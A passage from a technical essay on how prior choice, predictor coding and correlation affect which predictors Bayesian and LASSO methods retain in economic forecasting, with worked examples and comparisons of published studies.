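An analyst who kept every predictor above 50% would have kept three of these ten noise predictors, all in the two smallest datasets. In the country data, the noise predictors ranked fifth and sixth from the bottom out of 62, so the ranking was informative even though the 50% cutoff was not. In the equity premium data, one noise predictor ranked last of 18 and the other ranked third.

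The noise predictor at 71% may have been due to chance. Under the assumptions used above for the equity premium, 71% corresponds to an estimate about 2.25 standard errors from zero, which noise produces roughly once in forty draws. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of noise predictors per dataset and acknowledge that other draws could give different results. The rates for the country data are harder to attribute to chance, because both noise predictors were above 50%.

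The third test replaced the normal slab with a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails allow occasional very large coefficients. For industrial production, the version with the heaviest tails (four degrees of freedom) gave only 7 of the 130 predictors an inclusion probability above 50%. Some predictors that the normal slab usually included were now usually excluded, while others kept their high probabilities. For the court rulings, the number of predictors above 50% fell from 106 of 138 to 30.

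The expected number of predictors that matter is the sum of all the inclusion probabilities, not just those of the seven above 50%. If the other 123 averaged 10%, they would add about 12 to the total.

Fava and Lopes suggest that heavier tails make it easier to tell an included coefficient from zero, but this explanation is incomplete. They keep the variance of the slab the same for any given q and R², and at equal variance the density of a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom is about a third higher at zero than that of a normal distribution. Their experiment shows that the shape of the slab matters, but not why. Giannone and colleagues tried a slab that mixes a narrow and a wide normal distribution, which also has heavier tails than a single normal. They found results similar to their main ones but did not publish them.

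Heavier tails can also make the model miss a real predictor. Fava and Lopes simulated 68 observations on 16 predictors, only three of which had an effect. When those three explained about 46% of the outcome's variance, the model identified them correctly with any of the slabs. When they explained about 28%, the normal slab gave two irrelevant predictors inclusion probabilities above 50%. With the heaviest-tailed slab, no irrelevant predictor exceeded 50%, but one of the three real predictors fell below it. When they explained about 9%, the model did not identify them correctly with any slab.

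### How far the two papers disagree

Fava and Lopes agree with Giannone and colleagues that researchers should not assume sparsity in economic data without statistical evidence, but they disagree about whether the posterior for q can show that a dataset is dense.

The noise test is a good reason to doubt that many predictors are useful for forecasting the equity premium and the growth of countries. In datasets this small, high inclusion probabilities can reflect the prior, and Giannone and colleagues say that the equity premium data contain little information about model size. The evidence is better for industrial production, where the noise predictors received low probabilities and small models forecast worse than larger ones. The results with heavier tails still leave the number of useful predictors uncertain.

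Giannone and colleagues' simulations are evidence against a general bias towards density in their model. They simulated data in which all 100 predictors were relevant, where the LASSO retained too few, and versions in which only 5 or 10 had non-zero coefficients. When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the outcome's variance, the estimates of q were close to the true share. When the predictors explained only 5%, the estimates clustered near zero, so the model tended to look too sparse. The model also recovered the true share when the researchers drew the coefficients from a uniform distribution and gave the errors heavy tails and a changing variance.

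They acknowledge two limits of the method. It may perform poorly if the slab poorly approximates the true distribution of non-zero coefficients, though they say their results would still show that some reasonable priors do not lead to sparse posteriors. It can also mistake a sparse truth for a dense one when a few relevant predictors are highly correlated with many irrelevant ones that are not closely related to each other, because a combination of the irrelevant ones can then stand in for the relevant ones.

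Some predictors can be well supported even when the list as a whole is uncertain. In the data on countries, Fava and Lopes found one predictor with an inclusion probability of 98% and a negative coefficient whenever the model included it. The probability stayed above 90% under the prior with the heaviest tails. A researcher could defend the claim that this predictor is useful given the others, while admitting that most of the rest of the list depends on the prior.

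### The horseshoe's guess about the number of relevant predictors

The horseshoe has no q, but its global scale τ has a similar role. In *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, Piironen and Vehtari (2017) show how to translate τ into a number of predictors. They add up 1 − κ over all the predictors, where κ is the shrinkage factor, and call the sum the effective number of non-zero coefficients. A predictor adds almost 1 to the sum if the model barely shrinks its coefficient, and almost nothing if the model shrinks it nearly to zero.

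Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated with unit variance, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Before the model sees any outcomes, the average effective number is

m = K × a/(1 + a), where a = τ√T/σ.

For the dimensions of the industrial production data, K = 130 and T = 659, so √T is about 25.7. With σ = 1:

| Global scale τ | a | Average effective number of non-zero coefficients |
|---|---|---|
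| 1 | 25.7 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 2.57 | 94 |
| 0.01 | 0.257 | 27 |
| 0.0016 | 0.04 | 5 |

Solving the formula for τ turns a guess m₀ about the number of relevant predictors into a global scale:

τ₀ = m₀/(K − m₀) × σ/√T.

Guessing that 5 predictors are relevant gives τ₀ = 5/125 × 1/25.7, or about 0.0016. If τ is fixed at that value, the effective number of nonzero coefficients has a prior standard deviation of only about 1.5, so fixing it would be a strong assumption about how many predictors matter.

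Analysts usually estimate τ instead, commonly with a default half-Cauchy prior of scale 1. The median of that prior is 1, so half of its probability is on values of τ that imply more than 125 effectively unshrunk coefficients out of 130. Less than 1% is on values that imply fewer than 27. This default therefore favors models in which almost every predictor matters, even if a researcher describes the model as sparse.

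Informative data can correct for a poor choice of prior, but weak data may not. Piironen and Vehtari show this with 54 observations and 1,536 gene-expression measurements from a study of ovarian cancer. With the default prior, which looks neutral, the posterior for τ was almost the same as the prior, so the prior largely determined the result. When they set the prior's scale from a guess of three relevant predictors, the effective number of predictors was much smaller.

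Piironen and Vehtari recommend a half-Cauchy prior with scale τ₀, which leaves room for more relevant predictors than the researcher guessed. In the industrial production example with a guess of 5, it leaves about a 6% chance that τ is large enough to imply more than 37 relevant predictors. For forecasting, the guess can be rough. On four cancer datasets, the original horseshoe predicted better with a scale based on any guess between one and the number of observations than with the default scale of 1. They did not test whether the model would retain the same predictors across that range, so a researcher who reports a list still has to check.

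Fixing τ can make a model miss real predictors even when the assumed number of non-zero coefficients is right. Piironen and Vehtari simulated data with 400 coefficients, 20 of them non-zero, and fixed τ according to the true number. When the non-zero coefficients were four times the noise standard deviation, the model shrank them too much, because some irrelevant coefficients looked just as large by chance and counted toward the number that τ allowed for. When they were six times the noise standard deviation, fixing τ worked much better than the default.

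*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a linear model with uncorrelated, standardised predictors and a horseshoe prior on every coefficient. For other models, an analyst can repeatedly draw τ and the local scales from their priors, compute each κ, and add up the values of 1 − κ. *R2 Priors for Grouped Variance Decomposition in High-dimensional Regression* (2025) recommends plotting the distribution of these sums to see what the chosen settings imply.

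### Sparse and dense priors across variables and periods

Gruber and Kastner (2023) compared several priors in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* and found that none always forecast best, so researchers cannot settle on one prior's list of predictors on that basis. The main dense prior in their study was the Minnesota prior, a normal prior that treats a series' own past differently from the past of other series and shrinks the coefficients on older values more. In this version, the model estimates the strength of shrinkage from the data.

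Priors differ in how sparse they make the coefficients before the model is fitted to data. This sparsity can be measured on a scale from 0, when all coefficients are equally large, to 1, when only one is non-zero. For 1,000 simulated coefficients, the Minnesota prior scored 0.21 and the horseshoe 0.89. A spike-and-slab prior scored 0.45 with a prior inclusion probability of 0.5, and 0.95 with one of 0.01.

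Gruber and Kastner then fitted VARs to 21 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2020. In the model with one lag, the coefficients linking each series to the others' past values scored 0.60 under the Minnesota prior and 0.75 under the horseshoe. The data had narrowed the gap between the two priors but not closed it. The coefficients on each series' own previous value were dense under every prior. The prior therefore mattered most for the coefficients linking different series, which researchers usually interpret when they look for drivers. They consider it misleading to draw general conclusions about sparsity mainly from posteriors.

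In simulations with 200 observations, each prior did better when its assumption about the links between series was right. The horseshoe's coefficient errors were about 46% lower than the Minnesota prior's when only a tenth of the links were real, and about 32% higher when four-fifths were real but small.

For one-quarter-ahead forecasts of the US data, starting in 1980, the best overall model was a horseshoe with a separate global scale for each group of coefficients. The groups separated coefficients on a series' own past values from those on other series, and coefficients on recent values from those on older ones. With four lags, this model's total log predictive score was 54 points above that of a Minnesota prior with fixed shrinkage. The Minnesota prior with estimated shrinkage was 18 points above the same benchmark, and the ordinary horseshoe was 39 points below it. Adding groups to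 the horseshoe changed the score more than switching between the ordinary horseshoe and either Minnesota prior, which is easy to miss when comparing only one sparse prior with one dense prior.

The ranking also depended on the period and the outcome. The Minnesota prior with estimated shrinkage was very competitive until the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which the sparse priors with groups did much better. Gruber and Kastner also found that one prior had almost no support when they scored forecasts of all 21 series, but had the most support after 2010 when they scored only GDP, consumer prices and the main US interest rate. A researcher who chooses a prior by its forecasting record should therefore use its record for the outcome and period that the claim is about.

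More recent work has not settled the question. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) studies which risk factors belong in the equation implied by how investors price assets. With a uniform prior on inclusion, it found strong evidence for a dense equation. A prior that favoured few factors made the pricing less accurate, although the averaged model still did better than other specifications in the literature. The main findings about individual factors were less sensitive to the prior. The paper reports only one exception, a factor related to share prices after earnings announcements, whose inclusion probability fell below the threshold at the weakest level of shrinkage.

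*Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* (2026) provides an argument for sparsity. It fits a VAR with 20 series and four lags, which has 1,600 coefficients, under five priors. Three of the priors allow non-stationary models, whose behaviour can drift or explode instead of settling into a stable pattern. Only one of these three is sparse. Every posterior draw was stationary under that prior, and none was under the other two. This result favours the sparse prior over the other two if a forecaster has good reason to believe that the series are stationary. But a prior can also enforce stationarity directly without sparsity, and stable forecasts do not show that the model has retained the right predictors.

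### Checking whether the list depends on the prior

A researcher can test how much a list depends on the prior by refitting the model with different prior settings while keeping the data, units, horizon and selection rule the same. It is best to choose the settings before seeing any list, so that the preferred result cannot influence the choice. The following steps use the industrial production data as an example.

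1. **Vary the expected number of relevant predictors.** For the horseshoe, guesses of 5, 15, 30 and 65 give scales of about 0.0016, 0.005, 0.012 and 0.039 when σ = 1. For a spike-and-slab model, compare a uniform prior on q with one that favours small models. A Beta(1, 25) prior, for example, has a mean of 1/26, or 5 predictors out of 130.
2. **Vary how the prior treats large coefficients.** In a spike-and-slab model, replace the normal slab with a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and try a wider and a narrower slab. In a regularised horseshoe, change the limit on the largest coefficients.
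3. **Change the type of prior.** Fit both a spike-and-slab and a horseshoe model, and add a dense model such as ridge regression to compare the forecasts.
4. **Add noise predictors.** Add two random predictors, refit the model, and repeat with perhaps 50 new pairs. Real economic series often move slowly, which makes chance correlations larger, so the random series should have similar persistence.

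For each prior setting, the researcher should report the prior and posterior distributions of q, or of the effective number of coefficients, side by side. If the two distributions are nearly the same, the data provided little information about how many predictors matter, and the length of the list comes mostly from the prior. The researcher should also report the expected number of predictors, because the number above a cutoff can be much smaller.

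A table should give the range of each predictor's inclusion probability and coefficient across the settings. For a horseshoe model, the researcher can replace the inclusion probability with how often the chosen selection rule retains the predictor. The table should also include the noise predictors. In the industrial production data, a real predictor with an inclusion probability of 20% would be no better supported than one of Fava and Lopes's random series.

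The researcher should also compare how well each setting forecasts data left out of the fit, and give less weight to the list from any setting that forecasts clearly worse. Often the forecasts will be too similar to favor one list, as they were for the four priors in the simulated health records. If every reasonable setting retains a predictor, the researcher can report it without qualifying the claim by the choice of prior. If a predictor appears only when the prior expects about five predictors, the researcher should say that it is probably one of the predictors that matter if only a handful do.

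## How units and coding change the list

After choosing a prior and a selection rule, a researcher still has to choose the units and coding of each predictor. An interest rate can be in percent or basis points, two rates can enter separately or as one rate and the gap between them, and a set of monthly indicators needs a base month. These choices don't affect least squares forecasts, but they generally change the forecasts from shrinkage methods and can change which predictors are retained.

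### Why shrinkage depends on how the predictors are written

If a researcher records an interest rate in basis points instead of percentage points, every value becomes 100 times larger. Least squares divides the coefficient by 100, and the forecast stays the same. The forecast also stays the same if the researcher replaces the predictors with combinations of them, as long as the old columns can be recovered from the new ones by adding, subtracting and multiplying by constants. Both sets then give the same fitted values, because least squares chooses coefficients only by how well they fit the data.

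The LASSO penalizes the size of each coefficient at the same rate λ for every column. A coefficient of 0.3 per percentage point adds 0.3λ to the penalty, while the identical relationship in basis points adds 0.003λ, so the penalty does little to exclude the series in basis points. Units affect a Bayesian prior in the same way. A slab with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes an effect of 0.5 per percentage point typical if the rate is in percent, but an effect of 50 per percentage point typical if it is in basis points. *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) makes the point that transforming the data also transforms the prior.

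Most researchers therefore standardise each predictor by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the dependence on the predictors' units (though not SAVS's dependence on the units of the outcome). Researchers must still choose which combinations of series to use as columns, and standardising puts predictors that rarely change at a disadvantage.

### Two interest rates or one spread

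Suppose that growth is 0.5 percentage points higher for every point by which the long interest rate exceeds the short one. The true model has one predictor if the dataset has a column for this gap, called the spread, but two if it has only the separate rates, with coefficients of 0.5 on the long rate and −0.5 on the short rate.

After shrinkage the lists can differ by more than that. Suppose each interest rate has a standard deviation of 3 points and the spread between them has a standard deviation of 1, which implies a correlation of 0.94 between the rates. In standardised units the spread has a coefficient of 0.5, while the rates have coefficients of 1.5 and −1.5, so the LASSO penalty for the same forecast is six times as large with the rates. Suppose also that the penalty subtracts 0.15 from the coefficient of an uncorrelated predictor, and that there is enough data to ignore sampling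 error. The spread then keeps a coefficient of 0.35. If only the rates are available, the LASSO sets both coefficients to exactly zero, because it admits a first predictor only if the absolute value of its covariance with the outcome exceeds 0.15, and for each standardised rate that value is only 0.08. Two researchers with the same information would therefore disagree about whether interest rates help predict growth if one entered the spread and the other entered the two rates.

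Replacing the long rate with the spread can increase the number of predictors a model needs. If growth depended only on the long rate, a model would need one predictor from a dataset with both rates, but two from a dataset with the spread and the short rate, because the long rate is the sum of those two.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that using the change in a series, instead of its current and previous levels, forces the two levels to have equal and opposite coefficients. A model that uses changes can therefore retain one predictor where a model that uses levels needs two.

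Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also found that the choice of transformation affects forecasts. They forecast ten monthly economic series over 38 years with five machine-learning methods and two standard models. For eight of the ten series one month ahead, and nine of the ten three months ahead, the most accurate forecasts used levels or moving averages of the predictors, alongside or in place of the usual transformations.

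### Rare events

Suppose two yes/no predictors each raise the outcome by 1 when they occur, but one occurs in 50% of cases and the other in 1%. A yes/no predictor that occurs in a share p of cases has variance p(1 − p), so the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.10. After standardising, the coefficients are 0.50 and about 0.10, so a cutoff of 0.2 drops the rare predictor although its effect is just as large.

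Leaving out the rare predictor is reasonable for average forecast accuracy, because it accounts for only 0.01 of the outcome's variance, while the common predictor accounts for 0.25. But if the rare predictor marks a banking crisis, a reader who concludes from its absence that crises do not matter would be badly misled.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked out how the effect of a yes/no predictor's rarity depends on scaling. They suggest dividing the predictor by its variance for the LASSO and by its standard deviation for ridge regression. No such scaling removes the effect of rarity in the elastic net, which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties, so they adjust the penalty on each coefficient instead.

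When a dataset also has continuous predictors, the researcher must decide what size of change in them is comparable to a change from no to yes. Larsson and Wallin use two standard deviations but stress that knowledge of the data should guide the choice. For the LASSO, they then divide the yes/no predictor by twice its variance. The table shows the results of their formula, without sampling error, for a LASSO that subtracts 0.2 from standardised coefficients.

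| Each yes/no predictor divided by | Smallest effect retained, 50% of cases | Smallest effect retained, 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, whatever its frequency | 0.4 | 10.1 |
| Its standard deviation | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Twice its variance | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scaling in the last row treats equal effects equally, but it also retains more rare predictors that have no effect. In 200 observations the rare event occurs only twice, so its estimated effect is very noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, dividing the predictor by twice its variance raises the chance of retaining a real effect of 1 from about 8% to over 80%. It also raises the chance of retaining a rare predictor with no effect from 0.5% to 57%. Two occurrences are too few to tell these cases apart under any scaling. Larsson and Wallin likewise find that their remedy makes the estimates more variable, and that the best scaling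 depends on how noisy the data are.

The formulas assume uncorrelated predictors, but the pattern also appeared in simulations with correlated ones. In one simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 yes/no predictors, 20 of the predictors had a true coefficient of 1. The most unbalanced of these 20 had the same value in 99% of cases, and without scaling, the LASSO consistently set its coefficient to zero.

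One study compared standardising predictors with dividing each by its largest absolute value, on four real datasets. It chose the penalty by cross-validation and checked whether the five largest coefficients after standardising became zero under the other scaling. All five did in one dataset, and two, one and none did in the other three. Common software also differs on scaling. The R package glmnet standardises by default, while the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn recommends leaving yes/no predictors unscaled when the data contain mostly zeros.

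The same problem arises with spike-and-slab priors, which Larsson and Wallin did not study. For example, the rare predictor might have an estimated effect of exactly 1 from 200 observations, with a prior inclusion probability of 50% and a slab standard deviation of 0.5. Its inclusion probability would then be 27% if the researcher standardises it and 53% if the researcher leaves it as zeros and ones, so a cutoff of 50% would keep it only in the second case. Even 53% is weak support, because an estimated effect of zero would give 45% with the same coding.

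### Base categories and interactions

A predictor with several categories, such as the month, usually enters the model as one yes/no column per category, except for a base category that the others are compared with. For a shop whose sales are higher in December and equal in all other months, only the December column has a non-zero coefficient if January is the base, but all eleven columns do if December is the base.

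Here every base month except December gives a short list, but some patterns are not sparse with any base. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2025) gives the example of an outcome that differs only between the young and the old. A single column for being old captures this completely, while separate columns for each year of age need many non-zero coefficients.

One remedy is the group LASSO, which keeps or drops all the columns of a categorical predictor together. The list then shows that the month matters, without singling out December. *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018) calls the group LASSO a natural approach for categorical predictors. Kolesár and colleagues warn that such methods are hard to extend to models with interactions.

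An interaction is a product of two predictors, and it depends on where each is centred. If the outcome depends on (inflation − 2) × (unemployment − 5), a researcher who subtracts 2 and 5 before multiplying needs only one predictor. The expression expands to inflation × unemployment − 5 × inflation − 2 × unemployment + 10, so a researcher who multiplies the raw series needs three predictors and a constant.

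Larsson and Wallin found that standardising the interaction between a yes/no predictor and a continuous one shrinks it too much unless yes and no are about equally common. They recommend centring both predictors, multiplying them, and dividing the result by the product of their scales.

### How far coding moves an estimate

Kolesár and colleagues measured the consequences in three published studies that estimate the effect of one variable on an outcome, rather than forecast, and use a sparse method only to choose which other variables to control for. They tested how much the estimated effect changes when a researcher rewrites the controls in ways that would not change a least squares estimate.

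Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen study abortion and crime in 48 US states, and Giannone and colleagues took their crime data from this study. Of its 303 columns of controls, 9 are redundant because other columns can reproduce them exactly. The researcher has to drop 9 columns, and there are about 3 × 10¹² ways to choose them. Ferrara asks whether the deaths of semi-skilled white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers. Enke relates voters' moral values to their votes, using controls such as county and occupation that need base categories.

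Kolesár and colleagues re-estimated each effect with different redundant columns dropped. The table shows one outcome from each study, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Observations | Controls | Least squares | Replication of the sparse estimate | Range across codings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 576 | 294 | 0.006 (0.755) | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 |
| Black workers in semi-skilled jobs | 4,903 | 2,252 | 0.118 (0.126) | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 to 0.657 |
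| Votes for Trump in the primaries | 1,544 | 824 | −5.318 (2.660) | −7.778 (1.544) | −8.618 to −7.716 |

The replication implies that violent crime falls by about 16% when the abortion measure rises by one standard deviation. Dropping different columns gives falls of between 11% and 22%. When Kolesár and colleagues instead varied where they centred the controls before taking powers and interactions, the estimates ranged from −0.239 to 0.107, so even the sign was uncertain.

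The range for Black workers was over three standard errors, partly because Ferrara's selection rule keeps controls with large t-statistics. With a LASSO-based method, the range was about two-thirds of a standard error. Changing the base categories in Enke's study moved the estimates by a third to a half of a standard error.

### Two tests of sparsity

Even if the published way of writing the controls is not sparse, another might be. Kolesár and colleagues developed two tests of whether a few controls are enough. Both require fewer predictors than observations.

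The Hausman test compares the sparse estimate of the effect with the least-squares estimate. If the sparse model is right, both estimate the same effect, and any difference between them should be small enough to explain by the extra noise in least squares. A larger difference is therefore evidence against sparsity rather than against least squares.

The residual test compares how well the LASSO and least squares fit the data. Least squares always leaves a smaller sum of squared errors, because it also fits noise. With noise of variance 1, each irrelevant predictor reduces the sum by about 1. For data with the dimensions of the industrial production series (659 months and 130 predictors), the least squares sum would be about 130 smaller than the LASSO sum if only a few predictors mattered. Under equal noise variance and evenly spread leverage, the test rejects sparsity at the 5% level if the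 difference exceeds roughly 154.

Kolesár and colleagues applied the residual test to both the equation for the outcome and the equation that predicts the variable whose effect is being studied. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three studies. For five outcomes, they found no coding that passed every test.

Only the outcome equation resembles a forecasting model, and the evidence against sparsity is weaker there. In the original codings, the residual test rejected sparsity in that equation for two of the seven outcomes at the 5% level. The p-value for murder rates was 43%, which fits Giannone and colleagues' finding that only the crime data were clearly sparse among their six cases. But failing to reject sparsity does not prove it, since the tests' power is unknown. The residual test also assumes independent errors, and errors from forecasts several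 periods ahead are usually correlated.

### What carries over to forecasting

Kolesár and colleagues advise researchers estimating an effect to use least squares, with standard errors suited to many controls, unless the number of controls is close to or above the number of observations. Below that point, sparsity helps little. Under constant noise variance and similar conditions, it can cut the standard error of the effect by at most about 11% when there are a fifth as many controls as observations, and by at most about 29% when there are half as many. The 2026 version of their paper surveys 47 applied papers and finds that only 24% described the controls well enough for a reader to tell how they were coded.

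A forecaster cannot simply adopt this advice. If the predictors are independent and normal, using least squares with 40 predictors and 200 observations increases squared forecast error by about 25%, because a forecast depends on all 40 coefficients and not just one. When predictors outnumber observations, as in Kohns and Szendrei's data, Kolesár and colleagues accept that some restriction is necessary, such as sparsity or a limit on the size of the coefficients. But they say that researchers have to defend the restriction for the particular way they have written the variables.

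They also consider the dependence on coding less serious for prediction, because errors can average out over many forecasts and a forecaster can check accuracy on new data. These reasons don't apply to the list of retained predictors, since two codings can forecast equally well but retain different predictors, and no test sample contains the correct list to compare them with.

### What to fix and what to vary

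As with the prior settings, the researcher should choose one main coding and a few reasonable alternatives before seeing any list.

| Choice | Main coding | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous predictors | Standardise | Divide by the interquartile range |
| Yes/no predictors | Standardise, and report how often each occurs | For the LASSO, divide by twice the variance |
| Base category | The most common category | Each other category in turn, or a group method |
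| Levels, changes and spreads | The form that theory or past forecasting work suggests | Current and previous levels instead of changes; separate rates instead of spreads |
| Interactions and powers | Subtract the mean first | Subtract the median, or do not centre |

Each refit should keep the same procedure for choosing the penalty or prior scale. In a forecasting test, the means and standard deviations should come only from data available when the forecast was made.

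The researcher has to compare the relationships the model finds as well as the names of the predictors it retains. If the model retains the spread (the long rate minus the short rate) with a coefficient of 0.5 under one coding, and the long and short rates with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 under another, the lists differ but the finding is the same. If the model retains neither rate under the second coding, the researcher should report that it selects the spread only when the spread has its own column.

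## What happens when predictors are correlated

The long and short interest rates in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.94. Economic datasets often contain such pairs, because they include several interest rates, price indices and surveys that move together. When two predictors are near-duplicates, the data can show clearly that their shared information improves the forecast but give little evidence about which one to use.

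Suppose two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.99 and a true coefficient of 0.25 each, and a researcher has 200 observations with noise of standard deviation 1. Least squares estimates the sum of the two coefficients, 0.5, with a standard error of 0.07, but the standard error of each coefficient is 0.50, twice its true value. The forecast depends almost entirely on the sum, while which predictors are retained depends on how the method divides the sum between them.

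### How the LASSO and the horseshoe divide a shared effect

The LASSO penalty is the same whether one predictor has a coefficient of 0.5 or both have 0.25, so tiny differences in fit determine the result. With a penalty that subtracts 0.15 from an uncorrelated predictor's coefficient, the LASSO drops the second predictor if its sample covariance with the outcome is about 0.0035 lower than the first's. Sampling error gives that difference a standard deviation of 0.01. The LASSO therefore keeps only one of the two predictors in about 73% of samples, and it is equally likely to keep either one. A researcher who refitted the model on part of the data could easily find that it kept the other predictor.

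Significance tests after selection don't reveal the problem. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) considers four predictors in two identical pairs, where one member of each pair has a real effect. Tests designed to follow selection sometimes give a very small p-value for the wrong member, because its coefficient is estimated precisely once the other is out of the model. The elastic net keeps all four. The data support the conclusion that the model needs at least one predictor from each pair, but neither result expresses this.

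The horseshoe prior favours uneven divisions of an effect between correlated predictors. With τ fixed at 0.01, coefficients of 0.01 and 0.49 have about 75 times the prior density of 0.25 and 0.25. Both divisions fit the data almost equally well, so the posterior has two peaks, each with a different predictor's coefficient near zero. The posterior mean of each coefficient is about 0.25, which lies in the trough between the peaks.

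This affects any selection rule that uses posterior means. With 200 observations, SAVS keeps coefficients above 0.17, so it retains both predictors. If five near-duplicates shared the same total effect of 0.5, each would have a posterior mean of about 0.10, and SAVS would drop all five. Applying SAVS to every posterior draw would select each of the five in roughly 20% of draws, because a different one is large in different draws. Decoupling and projection are safer here because they are designed to reproduce the full model's predictions, which requires at least one of the five.

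### How a spike-and-slab prior splits the inclusion probability

Suppose that five predictors are interchangeable, that each has a prior inclusion probability of 0.05, and that the forecast clearly needs the information they share. If every combination of one or more of them fits equally well, the data rule out only the combination with none. The prior probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 0.226, so the inclusion probability of each becomes

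0.05 / 0.226 = 0.22.

A cutoff of 0.5 drops all five, although at least one is almost certainly needed.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of interchangeable predictors. Strong evidence here means the data are 1,000 times as likely if the model includes at least one of them as if it includes none, and weak evidence means 5 times as likely.

| Interchangeable predictors | Inclusion probability of each, strong evidence | At least one, strong evidence | At least one, weak evidence |
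|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98.1% | 21% |
| 2 | 51% | 99.1% | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | 99.4% | 45% |
| 5 | 22% | 99.7% | 59% |
| 10 | 12% | 99.9% | 77% |

If a predictor has an inclusion probability of 98%, adding two near-copies of it to the dataset would lower that probability to 35%. A low inclusion probability can therefore mean either that a predictor is useless or that it has good substitutes.

Equal fit is a realistic assumption for some priors. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, prove that it holds for near-perfect copies under the g-prior, a normal slab whose covariance matches the correlations among the predictors. With independent slabs, a model with more copies allows a larger total effect, so the fit depends on how many it includes. This changes the example only a little, since each of the five gets 0.29 instead of 0.22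 if the total effect is as large as three standard deviations of the slab.

Barbieri and colleagues also show that the median probability model keeps either all the perfect copies or none. If the prior inclusion probability were 0.5, each of the five copies would have a posterior inclusion probability of 0.52, and the cutoff would keep them all. The best single model for forecasting includes at least one copy whenever the probability that at least one belongs is above 0.5, and the number it includes makes no difference. They conclude that correlation usually reduces the median probability model's accuracy only slightly. But their detailed numerical study covers only two predictors, and in the example with five, the rule would discard the whole effect.

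Ghosh and Ghattas (2015), in *Bayesian Variable Selection Under Collinearity*, found in real and simulated data that separate and joint inclusion probabilities could give opposite impressions of strongly correlated predictors. They trace this to a posterior with several peaks, each at a different combination of predictors. A predictor's separate inclusion probability averages over the peaks, so it can be low for every correlated predictor even though each peak includes one of them.

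Software that approximates the posterior can make the problem worse. Variational inference, a faster alternative to simulating the posterior, looks for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions. A common version treats the inclusion of each predictor as independent of the others. Wang and colleagues point out that this version often selects at most one of two identical predictors, without showing that the other would do as well. Mai and colleagues keep the independent form but change the criterion for a close match, and they prove that the estimated inclusion probabilities approach the exact ones as the number of random draws increases. This fixes the approximation, but the exact probabilities in the example are still 0.22.

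### When the LASSO retains an irrelevant predictor

Near-duplicates are an extreme case. The LASSO can also go wrong at moderate correlations, and a larger sample doesn't necessarily help. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, derived a requirement called the irrepresentable condition. To check it, regress an irrelevant predictor on the predictors that truly belong in the model, and let aⱼ be the resulting coefficients. The condition is

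|Σⱼ aⱼ × sign(βⱼ)| < 1

for every irrelevant predictor, where sign(βⱼ) is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the true effect. For a fixed number of predictors, Zhao and Yu prove that if the sum exceeds 1, the LASSO's chance of finding the right set does not approach certainty as the sample grows, whatever the penalty.

Suppose two independent predictors each have a true coefficient of 1, and a third predictor has no effect but correlates 0.6 with each of them. Both a's are then 0.6, and their sum is 1.2, so the condition fails. The table gives the LASSO coefficients without sampling error. The first column shows how much the same penalty would subtract from the coefficient of an uncorrelated predictor.

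| Penalty | Each true predictor | Irrelevant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

No penalty makes the LASSO retain only the two relevant predictors. At low penalties it retains all three, and at penalties of 0.7 or more it retains only the irrelevant one.

This happens because the irrelevant predictor can partly replace the other two at a lower penalty. Giving it a small coefficient d lets the LASSO lower each true coefficient by 0.6d. The penalised sum of coefficients falls by 1.2d and rises by d, a net reduction of 0.2d, while the loss of fit is proportional to d², so it is negligible when d is small. In real samples, chance errors sometimes offset this reduction, so some very small penalty selects the right set in about half of large samples. More data do not raise that share.

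If the correlations were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the sum would be 0.8, and with unlimited data the LASSO would exclude the third predictor at every penalty. The same would happen if the correlations were 0.6 but the true effects had opposite signs, because the sum would be zero. Zhao and Yu simulated two similar cases with 1,000 observations. When both true effects were positive, the sum was 4/3, and the LASSO selected the irrelevant predictor first and never dropped it. When one effect was negative, the LASSO selected the correct predictors at a suitable penalty.

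Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by generating random correlation matrices. With 32 candidates, it held in 83% of cases when 4 predictors were relevant and in 22% when 8 were. With 128 candidates, it held in 43% of cases when 16 were relevant and in fewer than 1% when 32 were. The last case has nearly the same proportions as the industrial production data, where the posterior for q peaked at about 30 predictors out of 130. But correlations between real economic series are not random, and the condition holds for some regular patterns, such as a correlation that declines by a constant factor from each predictor to the next.

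Researchers cannot verify the condition in their own data, because it depends on which predictors are relevant and on the signs of their effects. Assuming that the retained predictors are the relevant ones does not solve this. In the example, a LASSO with a low penalty retains all three predictors, so there is no excluded predictor that could violate the condition.

Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to the LASSO's heavy shrinkage of large coefficients, which lets correlated but irrelevant predictors into the model to compensate. Spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors shrink large coefficients much less, so they should lead to this error less often. Choosing between near-duplicate predictors is still difficult with these priors, because the data contain too little information to tell them apart.

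### A comparison of priors on strongly correlated data

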